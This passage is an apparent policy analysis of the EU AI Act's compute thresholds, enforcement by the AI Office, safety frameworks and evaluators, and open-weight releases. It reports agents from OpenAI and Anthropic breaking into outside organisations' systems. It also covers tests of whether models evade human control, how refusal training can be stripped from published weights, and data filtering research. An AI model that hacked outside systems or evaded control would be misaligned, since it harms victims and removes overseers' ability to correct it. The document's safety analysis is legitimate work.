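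The result can change if the original developer doesn't disclose its training compute. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for other models. If the lower limit applied to V4-Pro, training on 113 billion tokens would be enough to exceed it. A company adapting a model of unknown compute could therefore take on legal duties after a hundredth as much training, which is a good reason to choose a model whose developer publishes its training figures.

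### Kolibri and two larger models

The estimates in the table cover pre-training and, for Kolibri, also the two later phases of training on text. The last row shows a hypothetical model with about as many active parameters as AI21's Jamba Large.

| Model | Total / active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Systemic risk presumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolibri | 78 billion / 3.5 billion | 24 trillion | 4.9 × 10^23 | no |
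| Dense model, little text | 300 billion / 300 billion | 588 billion | 1.06 × 10^24 | no |
| Dense model, recommended amount of text | 300 billion / 300 billion | 6 trillion | 1.08 × 10^25 | yes |
| Mixture of experts like Arcee's Trinity Large | 400 billion / 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | no |
| Mixture of experts with large active share | 400 billion / 94 billion | 20 trillion | 1.13 × 10^25 | yes |

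All five count as general-purpose models. A dense model with 300 billion parameters can fall above or below the higher threshold, depending on how much text it is trained on. The two 400-billion-parameter models are trained on similar amounts of text, but one exceeds the threshold because it uses seven times as many parameters per token. A model with 13 billion active parameters would need about 128 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, four times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

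Some models are close enough to the threshold that later training can push them over it. A recital in the act's preamble counts all computing meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training text. If a developer trained the dense model on only 5.4 trillion tokens to stay under 10^25 FLOP, the reinforcement learning estimated earlier would add about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and push it over. Later training may well have pushed V4-Pro over too. The developer would have to record compute at every stage to know.

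The rule also gives an odd result for EUROPA. The Commission linked the model's 400 billion parameters to the world's most advanced systems, but the possible EUROPA model estimated earlier would take only about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is well below the threshold at which the Commission's own law presumes a model has abilities comparable to those systems.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in more detail how developers can comply. It is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show the Commission that its own methods are good enough. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every general-purpose model, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to systemic-risk models.

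By September 2026 the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. At least 11 of the 21 come from outside the United States and China:

- Germany: Aleph Alpha and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs
- France: Mistral, LINAGORA and Pleias
- Italy: Domyn, Almawave and Fastweb
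- elsewhere: Cohere of Canada, Bria AI of Israel and Dweve of the Netherlands

The list of signatories includes no Chinese, Korean, Japanese or Indian developer of a large language model. It has shrunk since August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories, and some of the small firms among them are no longer on it. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation.

Aleph Alpha's *A Signature and a Stance* says that the company helped shape the Code at the AI Office's invitation. It praises the Code's transparency towards customers and its proportionality, which matters a great deal to a company of this size. Kolibri's training compute is well below 10^25 FLOP, so signing the safety chapter requires nothing of Aleph Alpha for now. Its signature is good evidence of how it handles documentation and copyright, but not of how it handles safety testing. The safety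 chapter could already affect Mistral and Domyn in practice, since they may have models above that threshold.

### What the AI Office can do and has done

The AI Office spent the first year talking to developers, and gained the power to compel them on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that build on one another. The office can demand documents, then test a model itself, and finally order changes. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) explains that such an order can go as far as restricting a model in the EU or recalling it. A structured dialogue normally comes first, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

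Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. For any company with a turnover below 500 million euros, the maximum is 15 million euros. Aleph Alpha's revenue in 2023 was below one million euros, so the maximum fine would have exceeded 15 years of sales at that rate. The Commission has to set fines in proportion to the case, and such a large one is unlikely, but the maximum is a much larger share of turnover for a startup than for Google.

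The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents model developers before the office, had found it very cooperative until then. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the required training summary. The office is therefore more likely to ask smaller developers about their data than about safety.

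The most serious cases so far concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into outside organisations' systems during the summer. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

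Lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If the exemption applies, the strictest rules would not cover a stage at which powerful models can already cause damage. The Commission reasonably replies that the act requires developers to deal with systemic risks that arise in development. It also treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as use that is essential to a service for customers. The case for exemption is weaker still when a test uses a model already on sale. The act's wording supports both sides, so a court may eventually have to decide.

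In September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By early December the Commission did not appear to have done so or to have fined a developer. Its capacity is also limited, with 36 staff in the evaluation unit shortly before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Implementing rules from July set out how the Commission may get access to models, including through programming interfaces (Sorainen, *European Legal Update*, 2026). The rules help with closed models but don't provide staff to test them.

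### Which authority is responsible in Germany

The AI Office, not a German authority, supervises Aleph Alpha as the developer of Kolibri. German authorities mainly supervise what companies and public bodies do with such models. Since 2 August, for example, a chatbot has had to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

The implementing bill that the German cabinet approved in February 2026 makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks, the central authority and the contact point for companies with questions. BaFin, the financial regulator, handles AI in the businesses it supervises, and existing product-safety authorities keep responsibility for products such as machinery and medical devices. The bill sets up an independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur for sensitive uses of AI in policing, migration and the courts.

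An EU amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved some of the supervision to Brussels in the summer of 2026. The AI Office alone now supervises a product if the same company or group developed both the product and the model behind it, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. If a Heidelberg software firm builds a chatbot on Kolibri for the city, the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible for it, but the AI Office would be responsible if Aleph Alpha built the same chatbot. After the merger, the AI Office would also supervise a Cohere product based on Kolibri. There are exceptions for law enforcement, the courts, financial institutions and some high-risk uses.

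When the Bundesnetzagentur needs to know how a model works, it can ask the AI Office to request the documentation on its behalf. This spares Aleph Alpha 27 national inquiries into the same model, but it makes German supervision depend on a small team at the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) notes that enforcement at the national level similarly depends on governments giving their authorities enough resources.

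The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI to 2027 and 2028. It justifies its changes partly by delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. It left the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, and the rules for model developers took effect as planned.

### Higher thresholds in California, New York and South Korea

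A 2023 order by President Biden made 10^26 FLOP a common threshold by requiring American developers to report training runs above that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other laws still use the threshold.

| Law | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Further conditions | In force | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | developer can contest the presumption | August 2025, enforced since August 2026 | test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the weights |
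| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | full duties only above 500 million dollars in annual revenue | January 2026 | publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue | January 2027 | publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | most advanced technology and a serious possible effect on life, safety or basic rights | January 2026 | assess and reduce risks, manage incidents, report to the science ministry |

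California's law requires smaller companies to publish basic information about a model above the threshold and to report critical incidents, but exempts them from the full safety framework. Unlike the EU's law, it bases duties on the size of the company as well as the compute used to train the model. A startup that trained an enormous model would have lighter duties in California than Google, although the model could be just as dangerous.

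No developer outside the United States and China seems to meet any of the three 10^26 thresholds. Domyn's Colosseum, at about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP if it is dense, used a little over a quarter of that compute. Cohere's annual recurring revenue of $240 million would also put it below the $500 million revenue threshold. South Korea's law does not cover the national models its government is paying for, because SK Telecom's A.X K1 used only about a fiftieth of the threshold compute.

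Mistral is the most likely to reach 10^26 FLOP first. It borrowed money to buy 13,800 chips, and if they run as fast as those that trained Large 4, they could reach that total in three and a half to nine months. Few companies would use so many chips on one model for so long, but Mistral plans to have far more chips by 2030.

### Whether compute is the right measure

The threshold stays fixed while the technology changes in two ways. Companies use more compute to train each model, so the threshold covers a growing share of models that are no longer among the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. Better methods also let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so models below the threshold gain the abilities that worried lawmakers when they set it.

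EU negotiators agreed on the act in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability has halved every eight months since then, as the 2024 estimate suggests, what took 10^25 FLOP would now take about 4.4 × 10^23, slightly less than Kolibri used. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, some 40 times as much as Kolibri. Yet the original GPT-4 scored below 40% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, while Kolibri reached 84.3% in Aleph Alpha's tests. This comparison exaggerates the gain in general ability, because Kolibri reasons at length before it answers and its training included far more practice at such problems. Still, the two models' abilities would not easily justify a rule that treats GPT-4 as a systemic risk and Kolibri as harmless.

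The EU act counts the compute used in reinforcement learning and other later training stages, so these stages are a smaller problem for its rule than critics sometimes suggest. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the act does not address compute used after release, although a model can solve harder problems when it reasons for longer or works in a team of agents. Two companies can therefore get very different results from the same model, while its official compute stays the same.

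Distilled models are harder to classify by training compute. If each of the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's distillation experiment had 10,000 tokens, training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a six-thousandth of the EU threshold. The total remains far below the threshold even with the compute used to generate the examples. To close this gap, New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than five million dollars. At four dollars per chip-hour, DeepSeek's experiment would have cost a tiny fraction of that, so the bill would not have covered the resulting model either.

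Regulators also depend on the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no government has an independent technical way to check these figures, or to detect a training run that a company has split up to stay below the threshold. In November, an open letter from the Future Society and other groups, summarised by Uuk, urged the EU to build the capacity to verify compute and test results. The AI Office can at least demand training records, which would settle cases that outsiders can't, such as Mistral Large 4.

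Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this but argue that no better measure is available early enough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that compute is objective and that regulators can act on it before a model is finished, whereas they can test abilities only once there is something to test. A company knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, but it may be surprised by what the model can do. The paper also predicts that better methods will make any fixed threshold outdated, and notes that the Commission can change the number without a new law.

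Supporters of compute thresholds also say that the thresholds don't affect most companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. This argument is more convincing for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP than for one of 10^25, which more than 30 models had probably passed by June 2025.

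Changing the compute threshold would solve only half of the problem. Raising it would free developers whose models are far from the frontier, such as a future German company with a dense 300-billion-parameter model, but it would also miss more models that are capable and efficiently trained. Lowering it would do the reverse. Designation works better for a small model with unusual abilities because the Commission can examine the model itself, but the Commission has to notice the model first, and 36 people can't test every new model. Compute is useful for deciding which developers the AI Office should question first, as *Beyond Training* proposes, but low compute is a much weaker reason to stop examining the others.

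## Whether safety oversight can cover more developers

Public evaluators can probably test the 15 or so most powerful models released each year, but not every large model as the number of developers grows. Few developers outside the United States and China publish much about how they test for dangerous abilities. Mistral, which builds the strongest models in this group, came last of nine companies in a July 2026 rating of safety practices.

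### What oversight takes

Oversight starts with developers testing their own models. Their staff check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it tries to evade human control when working as an agent. The cheapest tests are exam-style questions on subjects such as virology. Human uplift trials are more convincing. They compare how well two groups perform a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, one with the model's help and one without. These trials need recruits, weeks of work and often a laboratory. Testers also have to give the model tools and plenty of time to reason, because otherwise a low score may only reflect inadequate testing.

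A safety framework sets out what the company will do with the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American AI-testing nonprofit METR, reports that frameworks typically name the abilities that would require new precautions, describe how the company protects its weights and prevents misuse, and say when it would stop a release. A framework costs little to write but becomes expensive when a model crosses a threshold and the company has to delay a product.

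Outside evaluators can catch what the developer missed or preferred not to report. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that they often get limited access to the model, little information about it and little time. An evaluator who can only chat with the finished product can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has merely learned to refuse. To find out, the evaluator needs a version without the refusals, or the weights themselves. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

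Incident reports depend on somebody noticing the incident. A company that runs a model on its own servers can search its records for misuse, but Aleph Alpha can't see what a ministry does with a downloaded copy of Kolibri. Developers also have to protect the weights against hackers and dishonest employees, though for an open-weight model this matters only until release.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides for an evaluation team with its own resources, outside evaluators and a procedure for incidents. A team of eight at 150,000 euros each would cost 1.2 million euros a year. That is almost as much as the chip rental for the main phase of Kolibri's training, but only about 6% of the estimated rental for Mistral Large 4. Safety testing is therefore a much heavier burden for a small developer unless it can use simpler tests.

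### Who kept the Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company had to state in its framework which risks it would consider "intolerable". The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

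By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine of the 11 American signatories had done so, compared with none of the three Chinese signatories and three of the six from other countries. The table covers those six and some developers that did not sign. The scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the French nonprofit SaferAI.

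| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Safety framework | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) | yes | published | 24% |
| Naver (South Korea) | yes | published | 10% |
| Cohere (Canada) | yes | published | 8% |
| Samsung (South Korea) | yes | only for AI on its devices | not rated |
| Mistral (France) | yes | none published | not rated |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | yes | none published | not rated |
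| LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage (South Korea) | no | none apparent | not rated |
| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | no | none apparent | not rated |

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria, most of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest on this demanding standard, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 51%.

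The scores measure what companies promise in writing, but not whether those promises are well designed or kept. G42's third place needs a caveat because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Much of G42's score comes from rules on who makes decisions and who checks them, an area where only Anthropic did better.

Cohere ranks last in large part because its framework explicitly excludes nuclear and radiological risks and the danger that a model might act or copy itself without human control. Cohere (2025) does describe how the company identifies risks, limits them and tests its systems, including tests for vulnerabilities by outsiders and customers. Cohere left out the excluded risks because it considered research on them still immature. That view was defensible in early 2025 for a company selling modest business models, but it has been harder to defend since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's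 and Anthropic's agents broke into outside organisations' systems.

Naver published its framework early, in June 2024. It promised to assess its most capable models every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. This rule is clear, but the framework scored poorly because it has little detail on what would count as an unacceptable result.

None of the developers in the table appears to have published detailed results of tests for dangerous abilities, or a full outside evaluation of those abilities. Some publish narrower safety tests. For instance, LG used questions adapted to Korean society to check K-EXAONE for harmful answers, and Aleph Alpha measured political bias. These tests show how a model behaves in ordinary use, but not how much it could help someone build a weapon. The companies may have done more testing in private.

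### Why Mistral came last

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Mistral scored 0.33 on a scale where a straight A is worth 4.0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek scored between 0.47 and 0.88. Mistral failed in every area except information sharing, where it got a D-. The institute's first recommendation to Mistral was to publish a full safety framework, which Mistral had promised in Seoul two years earlier.

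The index relies mainly on public documents, so a company that is merely secretive can look like one that neglects safety. Mistral also did not answer the institute's questionnaire. Some indicators measure agreement with the institute, which campaigns against what it sees as extreme risks from AI, so a company that says those risks are exaggerated will lose points. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence.

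That doesn't explain Mistral's failing grades for risk assessment or for current harms, which is graded partly on standard safety tests. Other evidence also suggests that the company discloses little. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives it zero for explaining how it acquired its training data, since Mistral's stated policy is not to discuss its datasets. Developers in general became less transparent in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so Mistral is an extreme case of a common trend.

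Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC in September that the American debate about AI safety had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence", and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He has a point about his rivals, since the most serious known incidents of the summer involved American companies with much better ratings, but those incidents are not evidence that Mistral's own models are safe.

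Mistral may have written a framework without publishing it. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, it must give the AI Office a framework for any systemic-risk model, and Large 4 may be such a model. The rating also predates Large 4.

### The public evaluators

Outside the United States and China, the United Kingdom has the best-resourced national evaluator, but none of the main developers of very large models is British.

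| Evaluator | Opened | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year (2025) |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | 36 people in its evaluation unit (2026), about €9 million for outside technical help (2025 tender) |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | about 30 staff in late 2025, with plans to expand |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | 50 million Canadian dollars over five years |
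| Korea AI Safety Institute | 2024 | about 30 staff planned at its opening |
| INESIA (France) | 2025 | coordinates existing public bodies |

Germany does not appear to have a comparable institute. Its Federal Office for Information Security studies attacks on AI systems and advises on defences, and the Bundesnetzagentur will supervise many AI products. Germany relies on the EU AI Office to test models for dangerous abilities.

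In November 2024, national institutes and the EU's AI Office founded what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Germany is represented only through the EU. In 2025 the members published a joint test of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Korean, Japanese and Swahili. They found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. This matters for developers that market their models as strong in a local language, because most standard safety tests are in English. The institutes could run Mistral Large without Mistral's help because its weights were public.

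By December 2025 the UK institute had tested more than 30 leading models in about two years, or roughly 15 a year. Kumar and Manning's forecast, described above, implies that through 2028, 21 to 79 new models a year will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but 14 to 16 a year will come near the size of the largest training run. One institute of the British size could therefore keep up with the models near the frontier, but not with all those above the EU's threshold.

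The EU's 36 evaluators are in a similar position. The Code names four main risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. If testing a model for each risk took four people a month, each model would require 16 person-months of work. The unit could then test about 25 models a year if it did nothing else, but it also has to read companies' documents and deal with incidents. In a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter's drafters said they expected hundreds of models to pass the threshold before long and wanted the rules to concentrate on the most advanced.

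Developers outside the United States and China account for very little of this workload today. Of their models, only Mistral Large 4 and Domyn's Colosseum may have used more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The institutes could also divide the work, with Korea testing Korean models and Canada testing Cohere's, but only if they trusted each other's methods enough to accept the results.

### Whether weaker models need the same tests

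Developers can assess a new model's dangerous abilities by comparing it with a model that somebody has already tested, a method described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If the new model is clearly weaker, a full set of trials would probably reveal little. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, allowing lighter methods where a developer can rule out systemic risk.

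A model that is weak overall may still be strong in a dangerous field. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that Mistral Large 4 trails several Chinese open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' index, but that its best result was on a cybersecurity test. Mistral advertises Large 4 as the best open model for cyber defence, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). Many of the skills that help defenders find weaknesses also help attackers.

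Large 4 ranks a year behind the best models, but the frontier moves so quickly that a model of similar overall strength worried a leading laboratory only a year ago. On the rough estimate made earlier, Large 4 has an ECI of about 153, slightly above GPT-5's 150. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the model's reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry and added safeguards as a precaution. Large 4 does poorly on science tests, so it may well be less dangerous in biology than its overall score suggests, but outsiders can't tell without published tests.

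Mistral could reply that anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can already download a stronger Chinese one. This is a good argument that one more release adds little harm, but as a general rule it would let every developer justify a release by pointing to the least careful developer. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure their risks against those of competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively.

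Safeguards also vary, and a more capable or smaller model does not necessarily have better ones. In 2025 the American security company Enkrypt AI reported that Mistral's Pixtral models were 18 to 40 times more likely than leading American models to give dangerous information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Enkrypt sells safety testing, so it has an interest in alarming results. But *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), a newer comparison, also reports large differences between leading models, in this case in how they behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

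A sensible minimum for a model like Kolibri would be a few days of standard tests in biology, cybersecurity and agent behaviour, in both German and English. If the results were close to those of a model that had needed special safeguards, evaluators could run more extensive tests. Aleph Alpha could afford this testing, and a public institute could download the weights and repeat it.

### More developers, more weak points

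If each developer has the same independent chance *p* of a serious accident or theft in a year, the chance that at least one of *n* developers has one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 2% chance each, five developers have a combined risk of about 10%, and 20 developers about 33%. The formula shows why safety researchers worry about the number of developers, but its assumptions are crude. An accident with Kolibri would almost certainly do less damage than one with OpenAI's strongest model. The summer's break-ins came from frontier companies, which have the most capable agents and run the most of them. Small developers may have had incidents they didn't notice, so the public record doesn't prove that they are safer.

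A second worry is that competition makes developers rush. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, then at Oxford, modelled a race in which each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the first to finish wins. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. This result depends on the new teams having a chance of winning, and a developer that is a year behind with a fraction of the chips gives OpenAI little reason to rush. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing their competitors' actions. Their most important competitors are each other and the best Chinese companies.

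The longer a pause in development lasts, the more it matters whether companies behind the leaders join it. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would support a pause if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify. Mistral could stay out of a three-month pause without much effect, but during a two-year pause it might overtake the leaders, and Mensch has said that his company will not slow down. Its progress would probably slow anyway if the leaders stopped releasing models it could learn from, but negotiators could not count on that. An agreement meant to last much longer than the followers' lag would therefore have to include the strongest of them or restrict the chips they need.

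### Less concentrated power

The main argument for more developers is that a handful of companies and two governments should not control a technology this important. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, which the US Commerce Department ordered in June 2026 within days of the model's release, shows that this danger is real. Customers abroad had no say in the decision. But another developer reduces this control only if its model is a good enough substitute. Kolibri or Command A+ may be good enough for summarising a ministry's files. Customers would still need the leading models for the hardest research or for finding unknown software flaws, and those abilities give the models' owners the most power.

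Supporters also expect national developers to create independent expertise, because governments can hire people who have trained large models and know where developers can cut corners. So far, though, the countries with the strongest developers are not the ones with the strongest evaluators. France has Mistral, but the French institute mainly coordinates other bodies. The British institute built its expertise by hiring researchers and negotiating access to other developers' models. Google DeepMind's base in London also helps, because it gives Britain many people with frontier experience. A country without a large developer would find it harder to copy the British approach, but paying evaluators well is much cheaper than training a competitive model every year.

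Governments do take the rules more seriously when they have a developer of their own, as the third claim holds, but they often side with the developer. A domestic developer gives a government better information about how rules work in practice, but also a reason to weaken them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against strict rules. The act still passed with binding duties, partly because the European Parliament insisted on them. In July 2025 Mensch joined other European executives in asking the EU to postpone major parts of the act for two years.

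More developers could still improve oversight by giving regulators more sources of information about what is possible. If only two or three companies can build a certain kind of model, regulators depend on them for that information. The Swiss team behind Apertus has shown that a developer can document its data and respect website owners' opt-outs, which makes it harder for others to call this impractical. A developer that publishes a good safety framework likewise makes it harder for others to call publishing one impractical. Among the companies in this group, G42 has come closest to doing so, with help.

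### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at which governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies as signatories. The list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Call remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

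Mistral, Cohere, Domyn and Germany's Black Forest Labs signed, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Germany, South Korea, the United States and China are not among the signatories, and neither are Google, Meta and Aleph Alpha. The American treasury secretary took part in the talks but did not sign. If its merger with Cohere goes through, Aleph Alpha will belong to a company that has signed.

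Some of the promises would help with the shortage of evaluators. The signatories want common technical standards for tests, and they agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and gather them in a shared public collection. An institute in Tokyo could then use a British result instead of repeating the test. Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

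Other passages are loosely worded. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets a company decide that its model doesn't need any. The commitments to share information, report incidents and set up early-warning systems are vague. The signatories see value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements and in exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. The Call sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak.

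Developers also committed to being able to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. OpenAI can do that for nearly all uses of its closed models. Mistral can switch off its own service, but the commitment does not cover copies of Large 4 that customers have downloaded. The text acknowledges that people can strip the safeguards from open-weight models and calls for developers to address the problem without giving up the benefits of open release, but it does not explain how.

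The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, but each company agreed to produce a specific document by a set date, so anyone could see that Mistral had not delivered. The Paris Call sets no deadlines, so it will be much harder to tell whether Mistral has kept its word this time.

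## What changes when the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights can never take them back. Publishing most European and Korean models adds little danger at present, because anyone can already download stronger Chinese ones. It would matter much more if a European or Korean model became the strongest downloadable model in a field such as hacking or biology. EUROPA has to publish its model, and the European Commission wants that model to be among the best in the world.

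### Why developers publish weights

Public weights make a small developer less of a risk to its customers, who can keep running the model if the company fails. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes open-weight models as a dependable base that providers can't change or withdraw. Customers can also adapt the model to their own documents and pay only for the computing.

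Publishing weights also lets a company reach potential customers its sales staff have never contacted. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six sovereign model projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. Downloads bring in no money by themselves, but they make a company known to engineers who may later pay for support or a larger model.

Public weights also let outside researchers trace which internal calculations lead to an answer, or repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. But weights don't show what data a model was trained on. Aleph Alpha published the weights of Pharia in 2024 but described its training data only in broad terms, according to the OSAI Index.

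American companies now use similar arguments. In August 2026, Microsoft published an industry letter arguing that open weights would give Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on" (Microsoft, 2026).

### What the developer gives up

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the developer's inability to withdraw access or monitor use among the basic properties of open-weight models. The developer also can't force an update. If Aleph Alpha found a serious fault in Kolibri, it could publish a corrected version, but each authority would have to install it.

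Monitoring has stopped attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. Z.ai could do none of this for a downloaded copy of its GLM models. But the American order that suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 could not have taken a downloaded model away from European customers. Public weights protect honest users from losing access, and the developer can't withhold that protection from attackers.

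Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can remove that training. Filters that check users' requests usually run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded model comes without them.

A licence gives the developer some influence over large companies, but it won't stop somebody who is already planning a crime. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review if a company with annual revenue above ten billion dollars wants to offer the model as a service, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). TechInformed reports that Moonshot also published Kimi K3 under its own licence.

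### Safeguards that are harder to remove

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the beginning, so that there would be nothing for a later user to uncover. They filtered the training text in two steps:

- A program looked for terms typical of biology that could help with weapons. About 92% of documents in the main training set contained too few of these terms to raise concern and passed at once.
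- A small language model, trained on about 198,000 examples, read the flagged documents and judged which ones were actually a problem. This saved harmless biology texts from deletion.

The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. The strictest filter skipped the second step and deleted every flagged document, which made up 8.4% of the main training set. Even so, the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

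To test how durable the protection was, the researchers trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The protection lasted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as safeguards added only after training.

This is the most promising result so far, but it has clear limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and no combination of safeguards in the study withstood every attack. The 300 million tokens were only about an 1,800th of the original training text, so a determined group could try with more. The models were also small. Kolibri's training took about 20 times as much compute, and a more capable model might infer some of the missing facts.

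Filtering is probably less useful against hacking. A model needs the same programming skill to repair a security flaw as to exploit it, so removing that skill would make it a worse programmer.

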